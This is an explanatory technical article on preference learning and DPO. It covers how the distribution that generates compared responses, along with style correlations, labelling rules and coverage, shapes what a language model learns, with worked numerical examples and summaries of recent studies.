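# How the choice of sampled responses shapes what a model learns from preferences

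## What is sampled when a language model learns from preferences?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness, tact or a sense of what belongs in a summary. The judgments come from people or another AI system, and the responses almost always come from a language model. The choice of the model that generates the responses determines which kinds of answer are judged. If that model gives a certain kind of answer once in ten thousand tries, a thousand comparisons will probably include no judgments of it.

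### From a supervised model to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the three phases of the classic procedure. In the first phase, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses until it answers in roughly the right manner. The resulting model is a policy, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Running the model draws one response at random from that distribution.

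In the second phase the developers run the supervised model twice on the same prompt and show both responses to a labeller, who picks the better one. The labeller may be a person or, in a practice that Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as growing, another language model. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. To get from scores to choices they need an assumption about how labellers choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

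$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here r* is the true reward, which nobody observes, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). A response that is one point better wins 73% of its comparisons, and one that is three points better wins 95%. Because only the difference in reward matters, adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no choice probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Fitting means finding the scores r that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser of each pair.

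The third phase trains the policy. It generates responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of what scored well. The objective includes a penalty for leaving the supervised model, which in this role goes by the name of the reference model, π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

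The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. This is the reverse KL because it averages over the trained policy's own samples. β is the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

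The objective has an exact solution. With the true reward in place of the fitted one, it is the target policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r^*(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal outcome of training is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that when rewards are bounded, this factor is bounded too, and any response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after the multiplication.

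### One prompt, four kinds of answer

A single prompt with four kinds of answer, A, B, C and D, can illustrate these formulas. The supervised model usually gives A, while D is the best answer and the rarest.

| Answer | True reward | π_ref | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| C | 2 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| D | 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

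At β = 1 the factors are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.60, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives the fourth column. Halving β to 0.5 squares the factors, so D's probability is multiplied by 403 before the division. The average reward is 0.51 under the reference model, 1.20 at β = 1 and 2.05 at β = 0.5. The KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0 to 0.38 at β = 1 and 1.64 at β = 0.5.

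The target at β = 1 still gives the best answer less than one time in ten. This low rate is optimal under the objective, rather than a failure of training, because the reference model almost never gives that answer and the penalty is so strong.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r*(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

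$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log g(y_w)-\beta\log g(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad g(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

We can check this against the table. At β = 1, the probability of D rises from 0.01 to 0.088, a log ratio of 2.18, and the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.263, a log ratio of −0.82. The difference between the two log ratios is 3.00, which equals the gap in reward.

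*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the loss measures whether a policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. A policy can therefore get a pair right while still producing the other response more often. For example, the target policy at β = 1 ranks D above A correctly in this sense, but it still produces A three times as often as D.

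### Four distributions under similar names

The procedure so far has used the supervised model for two jobs, as the source of the responses and as the anchor of the penalty. Nothing forces one model to do both. The sampling distribution μ is whatever the compared responses came from. Kim and colleagues write out how a data point arises, and in the notation used here (with ρ for the distribution of prompts) the chance of seeing a given prompt and pair with y₁ as the winner is

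$$\rho(x)\;\mu(y_1\mid x)\;\mu(y_2\mid x)\;P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

The reference model π_ref does not appear in this expression. It enters later, through the penalty or the DPO loss. Besides μ and π_ref, there are the current policy π, which changes with every update, and the target π*, which we cannot sample from at first because it depends on the unknown reward.

Theorists have not always kept these apart. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, remark that some earlier work takes μ to be the reference model and other work does not. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, treat the preferences, μ, π_ref and the learned policy as separate objects from the start. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so that a larger value loosens the penalty.)

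The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so π equals π_ref at the first step of training. If the pairs also came from the supervised model, μ is the same distribution too. From the first update on, π moves towards π* and away from μ, and it is furthest from μ when training has gone well. For example, a policy that reaches the target at β = 0.5 gives answers C and D 76% of the time, whereas the sampling distribution gave them 10% of the time. The target π* equals π_ref only if all the responses that the reference model can give are equally good, or in the limit of an infinite penalty.

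The reference model can also change. Chen and colleagues note that practitioners now mix in data from current models and periodically refresh the reference model. If we train to the exact target at β = 1, make the result the new reference, and train again without changing β, the exponential factors multiply and produce the β = 0.5 column of the table.

Although μ appears in neither the objective nor its solution, it still affects what a model learns in practice. Chen and colleagues observe that under Bradley–Terry, some objectives have the same optimum for every sampling distribution. For DPO, this requires unlimited data, a policy flexible enough to fit them and a μ that gives every response some probability. Under these idealised conditions, sampling uniformly over A, B, C and D would lead to the same π* as sampling from the reference model. In real training, data are limited, some responses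 never turn up and labellers do not follow Bradley–Terry, and each of these makes the result depend on μ. Kim and colleagues argue that uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as data accumulate, while noise in the preferences stays. That is right about sampling error, but collecting more pairs from the same μ does not change the distribution they come from.

### What the DPO paper assumed, and what it advised

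The general DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins by sampling both responses from the reference model. They note that in practice people would rather reuse a public dataset than collect a new one, and the responses in public datasets come from someone else's model. If that model is available, they recommend using it as the reference. If not, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses alone and using that as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the unavailable source model and the π_ref in the loss.

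Direct Preference Optimization used response pairs from a different source in each of its three experiments. For film reviews, it generated the pairs itself and labelled them with a sentiment classifier. For summaries of Reddit posts, it used human preferences between samples from a different, though similarly trained, supervised model. For dialogue, it used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations whose paired responses came from an unknown large model. It therefore followed its own advice for such cases, first fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred responses and then starting preference training from the result.

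Such a model is a usable anchor, but it does not recover the distribution that generated the pairs. In the four-answer example, if both responses come from the original π_ref and labellers follow Bradley–Terry, the winners are A, B, C and D in proportions of about 0.47, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02. A model fitted to these winners is close to π_ref but already leans towards the better answers. With this model as the anchor, the target at β = 1 becomes 0.16, 0.35, 0.37 and 0.13, as if the penalty had been lowered.

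### On-policy and online

Two distinctions from reinforcement learning describe how μ relates to the policy in training, and writers often merge them. Data are on-policy if the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. Training is offline if it uses a fixed dataset, and online if new data are added during training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that the first distinction concerns where the responses come from, and the second concerns whether the dataset is fixed.

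*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a single number, F, to describe how often new pairs are collected. Over T training steps, the developers sample pairs from the current policy F times, at even intervals, and have them labelled. With F = 1, all the pairs come from the supervised model at the start, which is offline training. With F = T, every step has its own new pairs, so training is on-policy throughout. Any F above 1 counts as online, which makes on-policy training the extreme case of online training. In a run of 625 steps, F = 2 means sampling a second batch about halfway through, and each batch is strictly on-policy only for the first update that uses it.

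Online training can use mostly off-policy data. In the procedure Kang analyses, each round samples from the latest policy but refits the reward model on all the data gathered so far. If every round adds the same amount of data, nine tenths of the comparisons after ten rounds come from earlier policies. The penalty is still computed relative to the original model.

The word "online" can also mislead when applied to classic reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy generates new responses throughout the third phase, and the reward model scores them. But Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that this reward model was trained on the same fixed set of pairs that an offline method would use. The new responses therefore add no new preference judgments, and the reward model's scores are guesses wherever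 the original comparisons don't settle which response is better.

Individual papers use these terms even more loosely. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) shorten "online on-policy" to "online" and "offline off-policy" to "offline", and say they are following the literature. *Tulu 3* (2024) counts a pair as on-policy if one of its two responses came from the supervised model. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) calls any response on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold. By that definition, with a threshold below 0.01, all four answers in the example are on-policy no matter which model wrote them. Two papers that recommend on-policy data may therefore be recommending different things.

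### Where developers get their responses

The simplest choice is still to sample from the supervised model. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an AI agent for long research tasks, ran its supervised model several times on each task, scored the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO, with the frozen supervised model as reference. Selecting pairs this way widens the gap between winner and loser, so the two responses are not independent draws from μ. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) takes selection further by generating a large pool of responses and paying for labels on only the most informative comparisons, since a human label often costs far more than another response.

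Sampling from the current policy keeps μ close to π, but it requires stopping training repeatedly to generate and label responses. With an AI judge, this only takes computing time. Xu and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to call in human annotators at every step, so they looked at small values of F.

Many recent models learn from responses that other models wrote. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports that preference data is now often off-policy and frequently generated or filtered by a teacher model. For the reasoning version of the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers took every preferred response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, a recipe from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). *EngGPT2* (2026) reports preference data from the same two models. No labeller compares the responses in the Olmo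 recipe. The larger model's response is always treated as preferred, so the preferred and rejected responses come from two different distributions instead of a common μ.

Mixtures are common too. For prompts already used in supervised training, the Tülu 3 developers made 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 on-policy ones, with GPT-4o as the judge. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) combines samples from the supervised checkpoints with responses from outside models ranging from SmolLM2 1.7B to GPT-4o. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a DPO stage of Olmo 3 that combines 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs with a GPT model as judge, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In the Qwen pairs, anything that reliably distinguishes the large model from the small one also distinguishes winners from losers, whether or not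 a person would care about it.

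## What can comparisons between one model's outputs not reveal?

A labeller who compares two answers from the same model can only react to what differs between them. If both answers open with a compliment, the choice between them doesn't show whether people like compliments. This can be derived in one line from the Bradley–Terry model, and the same derivation shows how much variation a developer needs before a preference can be learned.

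### Why shared traits cancel

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of measurable traits φ(x,y), such as accuracy, length and the number of bullet points, plus a term c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Write Δ for the difference in traits between the two responses. Then

$$r^*(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)+c(x),\qquad P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$$

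The term c(x) cancels, and so does every trait that has the same value in both responses, because its entry in Δ is zero. Real rewards are not linear, but anything they add equally to both responses still cancels.

The precision of the fitted weights depends on the information that an average comparison carries about θ:

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}\big],\quad p=\sigma(\theta\cdot\Delta),\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\Delta^{\top}\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\mu}(\phi\mid x)\big]$$

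With n comparisons, the variance of the estimate is roughly the inverse of nI. The second equation holds when both responses are independent draws from μ, since the difference between two such draws has twice the variance of one. So what we can learn about θ from comparisons depends on how the traits vary among μ's responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the responses don't vary in some direction v, so that v·Δ is zero for every pair. Then, for any number t, the weights θ and θ + tv both give the same probability for each comparison, and more data from the same μ will never favour one over the other. The fitted weight along v comes instead from the prior, which includes the network's starting parameters, the regularisation and the effects of pretraining. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this linear model and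 rules the problem out by assuming that the trait covariance under the target policy is positive in every direction, or else by restricting the analysis to the directions where it is.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal a preference about a feature that varies only between prompts. If a model always answers how-to questions with a list and everything else in prose, half of its responses might contain lists, but no labeller would compare a list with prose.

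### A style that 98% of responses share

Suppose a model ends 98% of its responses with a summary, whatever the prompt. In a pair of independently sampled responses, exactly one has a summary with probability 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.92%. Only these pairs, about 392 out of 10,000, contain any information about whether readers want the summary.

The 392 pairs that differ in the summary are still enough to detect a strong preference. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the standard error of the summary's weight is about 2/√392, or 0.10. A two-point dislike of the summary, which would make the response without it win 88% of the time, would be obvious. A dislike of 0.2 points, which would make that response win 55% of the time, would be only two standard errors from zero. With 1,000 pairs in total, only about 39 differ in the summary, and the standard error rises to 0.32. Testing whether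 the summary helps in long answers but not in short ones would require dividing those 39 pairs further.

Suppose readers do prefer responses without the summary by two points. The target policy would then omit it from 13% of responses at β = 1 and from 53% at β = 0.5. A reward model that misses this preference and gives the summary no weight leaves the rate at 2%, so the trained model keeps adding the summary only because the reference model already did.

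### When style and quality move together

Traits can also vary a great deal and still be hard to separate. A model's longer answers may usually be its more complete ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the two traits' differences within pairs, and give each difference a variance of one. Correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1−ρ²). (This treats every contest as nearly even, so that p(1−p) is constant.)

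| Correlation ρ | Variance of each weight | Variance of their sum | Variance of their difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 1.03 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 1.01 | 200 |

At a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many comparisons to learn either weight as precisely as when the features are uncorrelated, but the sum of the weights becomes easier to learn. A reward model can therefore predict choices between this model's responses very well and still have a badly wrong weight on length. Testing it on more pairs from the same model won't expose the error.

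Some of these correlations are not obvious. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt, so rewarding brevity on such prompts also partly rewards siding with the poster.

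### How alike are the outputs, in fact?

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, two answers from the same model scored 0.66 on average, and two from different models scored 0.50. The researchers also trained a classifier to guess which of the five models had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

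Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, does not seem to change this signature much. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures had produced a response, its accuracy was only 37.9%, again against 20% for chance. A developer who raises the temperature to get more varied pairs will probably get much the same style.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of how similar models' responses to open-ended requests are. They took 100 prompts from real chatbot use and drew 50 responses per prompt from each of 25 models. They then turned each response into a vector whose direction reflects its content and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For a single model, the average similarity among responses to one prompt exceeded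 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Jiang and colleagues compared these similarity scores with those for responses to unrelated prompts, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but they caution that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the same data to build a stricter baseline from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but much smaller than it first appeared. Whether people would converge less is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but set it aside because they suspected that a language model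 had written most of the submissions.

For preference learning, it is more useful to know how often a particular trait appears than how similar responses are on average. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to record what each response to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. If both responses in a pair were drawn at random from that pool, 31% of pairs would have one response that used a river and one that didn't. In the original team's pool, 90.2% of responses used a river, so only 18% of pairs would differ in this way.

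The similarity scores also don't capture most of what people mean by a model's style. In the same embedding, two responses to different prompts score 0.111 when they come from the same model and 0.109 when they come from different models, yet a trained classifier can tell the models apart almost perfectly. The classifier can only use traits that differ between models, so a habit shared by all five would not help it. Neither measurement gives the covariance of the traits a developer cares about, which has to be found by counting those traits in the actual pairs.

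### When the source gives away the label

Taking the two responses from different models supplies the missing variation in style, but this can be worse than having none, because style then varies together with every other difference between the models. In the extreme case, one model's response is always labeled as preferred, as with the two Qwen models in the Olmo 3 recipe.

Suppose the winning model's responses always show a certain style and the losing model's never do. If s is the weight on that style, Δ holds the differences in other traits, and θ holds their weights, the fitted probability of the recorded label is σ(s + θ·Δ). Raising s alone pushes the loss towards zero. For two responses that are otherwise equal, the loss falls from 0.69 at s = 0 to 0.007 at s = 5. The gradient for θ is scaled by 1 − σ(s + θ·Δ), which falls from 0.5 to 0.007 over the same range. Once the style accounts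 for the labels, very little gradient remains for learning about quality.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw something like this in six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from before 2025. In one condition, they used GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 safety-related prompts as the winners and the trained model's own answers as the losers. In another, a reward model picked the winner and loser from the trained model's own answers. With GPT-4o as the winner, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate winners from losers almost without error. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fully harmful answers to 56% of the test requests, compared with 16% when it had learned from its own outputs. The damage was specific to safety. When the researchers applied the same two recipes to general prompts, the resulting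 versions of Llama-3.1-8B had the same average score on five general benchmarks.

The comparison changes both the labelling rule and the mixture of sources, since the first condition uses a fixed label and the second a reward model's judgment. An intermediate condition helps a little to separate their effects. When the reward model chose winners and losers from a pool of 11 models' answers, the harmful rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 30%. So the labelling rule may account for a good part of the gap, and the mixture of sources for some of the rest.

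Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested the effect of the labelling rule alone. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and paired an answer from Gemma-2-9B with one from the weaker Mistral-7B. A reward model preferred Gemma's answer about 70% of the time. The researchers trained models on the same pairs in two separate runs, one using the reward model's labels and the other always labelling Gemma's answer the winner. Llama-3.2-1B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, started at 14.2%. It rose to 20.0% with the reward model's labels and fell to 10.3% when Gemma's answer always won. Across two Llama models with four scores each, always choosing Gemma's answer left six of the eight scores below their starting points.

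Gemma's answers contained more emojis, and this difference also appeared in the trained model's outputs. But the fixed rule that the stronger model always wins contradicts the reward model on about 30% of pairs, so mislabelling must explain some of the damage. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this rule than against mixing sources in itself.

### Length, lists and jargon in reward models

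Ordinary preference datasets have milder imbalances, but reward models can still exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which combines several public datasets. Responses with list-style formatting were preferred over responses without it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%.

To find out what four reward models had learned from this collection, they needed pairs that differed in one trait and little else. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. The cancellation of shared traits helps here, because GPT-4o rewrote both texts and most of its own style drops out of the comparison. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait.

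The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. They chose the longer version about 60% of the time and the version with a list about 90% of the time. People mostly agreed with them about lists, so a strong preference for a format is not in itself an error. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between having more of the trait and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The jargon result is the most informative because a 54% tilt in the training data is easy to overlook.

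### AI labellers and familiar style

When a language model labels the data, its stylistic biases enter the labels. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this in evaluation. They fine-tuned student models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then used the same three models to judge the students against one another. Their score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with the larger Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends heavily on the pair of models.

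The effect also extends to judges related to the teacher. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 2.8% with older related models. The judges did not need to recognize their own students' answers, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to pick them out. A small trained classifier, however, could attribute answers to the right student 82.4% of the time.

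In one experiment on preference data, the teachers wrote none of the training text and only chose between pairs of responses, which were then used for DPO. The score fell to 5.2%, from 23.6% when the student imitated the teachers' answers. The experiment used only one student and one pair of teachers, but it suggests that a labeller's choices pass on much less of its taste than its prose does.

Pairs from a single model are less exposed to a labeller's bias toward familiar styles. If a labeller adds half a point for a familiar style and both responses have that style, the bonus cancels. If only one has it, that response wins 62% of comparisons in which the two are otherwise equal. The risk is therefore greatest in a mixed pool that includes responses from the labeller or related models.

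### Which remedy suits which fault?

Sampling from more than one model can supply variation that a single model's outputs lack. Suppose a second model, which never ends its answers with a summary, joins the model that does so 98% of the time. If a coin toss picks the source of each response, 4,998 of 10,000 pairs differ in the summary, compared with 392 when both responses came from the first model. But 4,900 of those 4,998 pairs also compare one model with the other, so the effect of the summary is hard to distinguish from the effect of the models' other differences. Asking each model for both styles, in a random order, would separate the summary from its source, but it would require generating more responses.

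Using more models does not guarantee more styles, either. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. Text from other sources also has a coverage problem, because the policy may rarely produce anything like it.

Changing the prompt is an easier way to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in the voice of a startling poet, or told the model to avoid what other models would write. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were still as good.

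Matching the two responses for style removes the shortcut, since a trait they share cannot predict which one wins. But the model then learns nothing about whether people want that trait. Huang and Goyal divided the reward model's margin between two responses by how different the texts were, and used the result to choose pairs. With the same five Mistral answers per prompt, Llama-3.2-1B scored 21.7% on AlpacaEval when trained on these pairs, compared with 19.4% when trained on the best and worst answers. When the pairs came from Llama-2-7B's own outputs, choosing them by similarity alone cut the score from 22.4% to 14.8%, because the most similar responses have no differences worth learning from.

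Matching responses on a few named traits may not remove the shortcut. When Wang and colleagues equalised average length in one of their mixed datasets, the harmful rate went from 51% to 49%. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60%. This fits a result from Sun and colleagues, whose classifier identified which of four open models wrote a response 96.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 93.0% when the models were told to answer briefly, and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text.

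Rewriting responses can break a link between style and quality because it changes the style while trying to keep the quality the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add an unwanted trait to losing responses and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. To use this method, developers must already know which traits to penalize. GPT-4o also rewrote only the losing response in these training pairs, unlike in the test pairs, so the reward models could learn to treat GPT-4o's style as a clue to the label.

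Rewriting is less effective at hiding where a text came from. After another model had paraphrased the answers of the five chat models, Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the source with 91.4% accuracy. Rewriting does somewhat reduce the bias of AI judges. When Li and colleagues had a third model neutralise the students' style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set also worked. On pairs with human labels, it reduced a measure of the judge's one-sided errors from 17.8 to 7.3, while paraphrasing slightly raised it. The calibration needs held-out data, which takes little extra work if a developer already collects some human labels.

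Style controls, such as a penalty on length, adjust the reward after the comparisons have been collected. They suit a known bias but can push the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty per token. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The penalty probably had this effect because caveats take up tokens, and reward models tend to score responses without them as confident.

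Measuring across prompts can also make a control look successful. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction that reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over a pooled set of responses. But the comparisons that train a policy are between responses to the same prompt, and within individual prompts the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one.

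## How is coverage measured, and how much does each training method need?

Comparisons give no information about a trait that all the sampled responses share, or about a response that the source never produces, unless that response resembles one that labellers saw. Training methods treat these missing responses differently, and much of the theory of preference learning is about which methods still work despite them. The support of the sampling distribution μ is the set of responses to which μ gives non-zero probability. Coverage describes how well μ represents the responses that some other policy would give, and is usually measured by the ratio of the probabilities that the two give a response.

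### What the DPO loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses that appear in the pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what this leaves undetermined. Take any policy π that minimises the loss, multiply its probabilities for all the sampled responses to a prompt by the same factor k(x), and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way at all:

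$$\pi'(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}k(x)\,\pi(y\mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is in the support of the data}\\[2pt] \text{anything that makes the total one} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The new policy π' also minimises the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. The common factor adds log k(x) to both ratios, so log k(x) cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

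Suppose that in the four-answer example the pairs contain only A, B and C. At β = 1, the loss then fixes only the proportions of these three answers, at 0.60 : 0.82 : 0.67. With those proportions, a policy that gives D 1% of the time has the same loss as one that gives D 90% of the time. By contrast, the penalised objective that DPO replaces has a single best policy, because its KL term averages over everything the policy can produce.

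Kim and colleagues also report that one step of gradient descent makes a response more likely if its true chance of beating the responses it is compared with in the data is higher than the current policy implies, and less likely if that chance is lower. The size of the change is proportional to this gap and to how often the response appears.

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the policy implies that every answer has a 50% chance of winning. The true chances against an opponent drawn from π_ref are 39% for A, 61% for B, 80% for C and 91% for D, so the result predicts that A falls and the other three rise. D has the largest gap, at 41 points, but it is sampled so rarely that B's 11-point gap produces a push about eight times as strong.

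According to the same theorem, a response that never appears in the data keeps its probability. This is the least realistic part of the theorem, because the formula includes only a response's effect on itself. Responses in a real network share parameters, and their probabilities must add up to one, so updates for other responses change its probability too. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model on a single pair, the winner became more likely and the loser less likely, as predicted, but a third response with nearly the same meaning as the winner also became more likely. When they took a training step on the whole dataset, many winning responses became less likely. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of it to such overlaps in meaning.

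### Why full support is not enough

A language model chooses each token using a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. Every possible string is therefore in the model's support, meaning the model could generate it. Unlimited comparisons would eventually test every response, but real datasets are much smaller and leave many responses untested.

Among 1,000 pairs drawn from π_ref in the four-answer example, about 20 contain D. Roughly 12 of these compare it with A, 6 with B and 2 with C. The Bradley–Terry model puts all the answers on one scale, so the comparisons with A and B also help estimate D's reward relative to C's. But even if we knew the rewards of A, B and C exactly, the standard error of D's reward would be about 0.8.

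An error of that size changes the target policy more when the penalty is weak, because the policy depends on reward divided by β. At β = 1, D's correct share is 9%, and an error of 0.8 lowers it to 4% or raises it to 18%. At β = 0.5, the correct share is 34%, and the same error lowers it to 10% or raises it to 72%.

An answer that appears in few comparisons can also win all of them. In about one dataset in six, D wins every comparison against a different answer. No finite score for D then fits the data best, and if each answer has its own parameter, DPO pushes the model towards always answering D. This does little harm when D is the best answer, but with only 100 pairs, an answer as rare as D and no better than A would also win all its comparisons in about one dataset in six.

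### From every policy to a single one

The strongest condition, global coverage, requires one constant to bound the probability ratio for every policy, prompt and response:

$$\max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\ \le\ C_{\text{glo}}\qquad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

One of these policies always gives the rarest response, so the constant is at least one divided by the lowest probability under μ. It is 100 in the four-answer example. It is much larger for real text. A summary of 53 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the constant would be at least about 10¹⁶.

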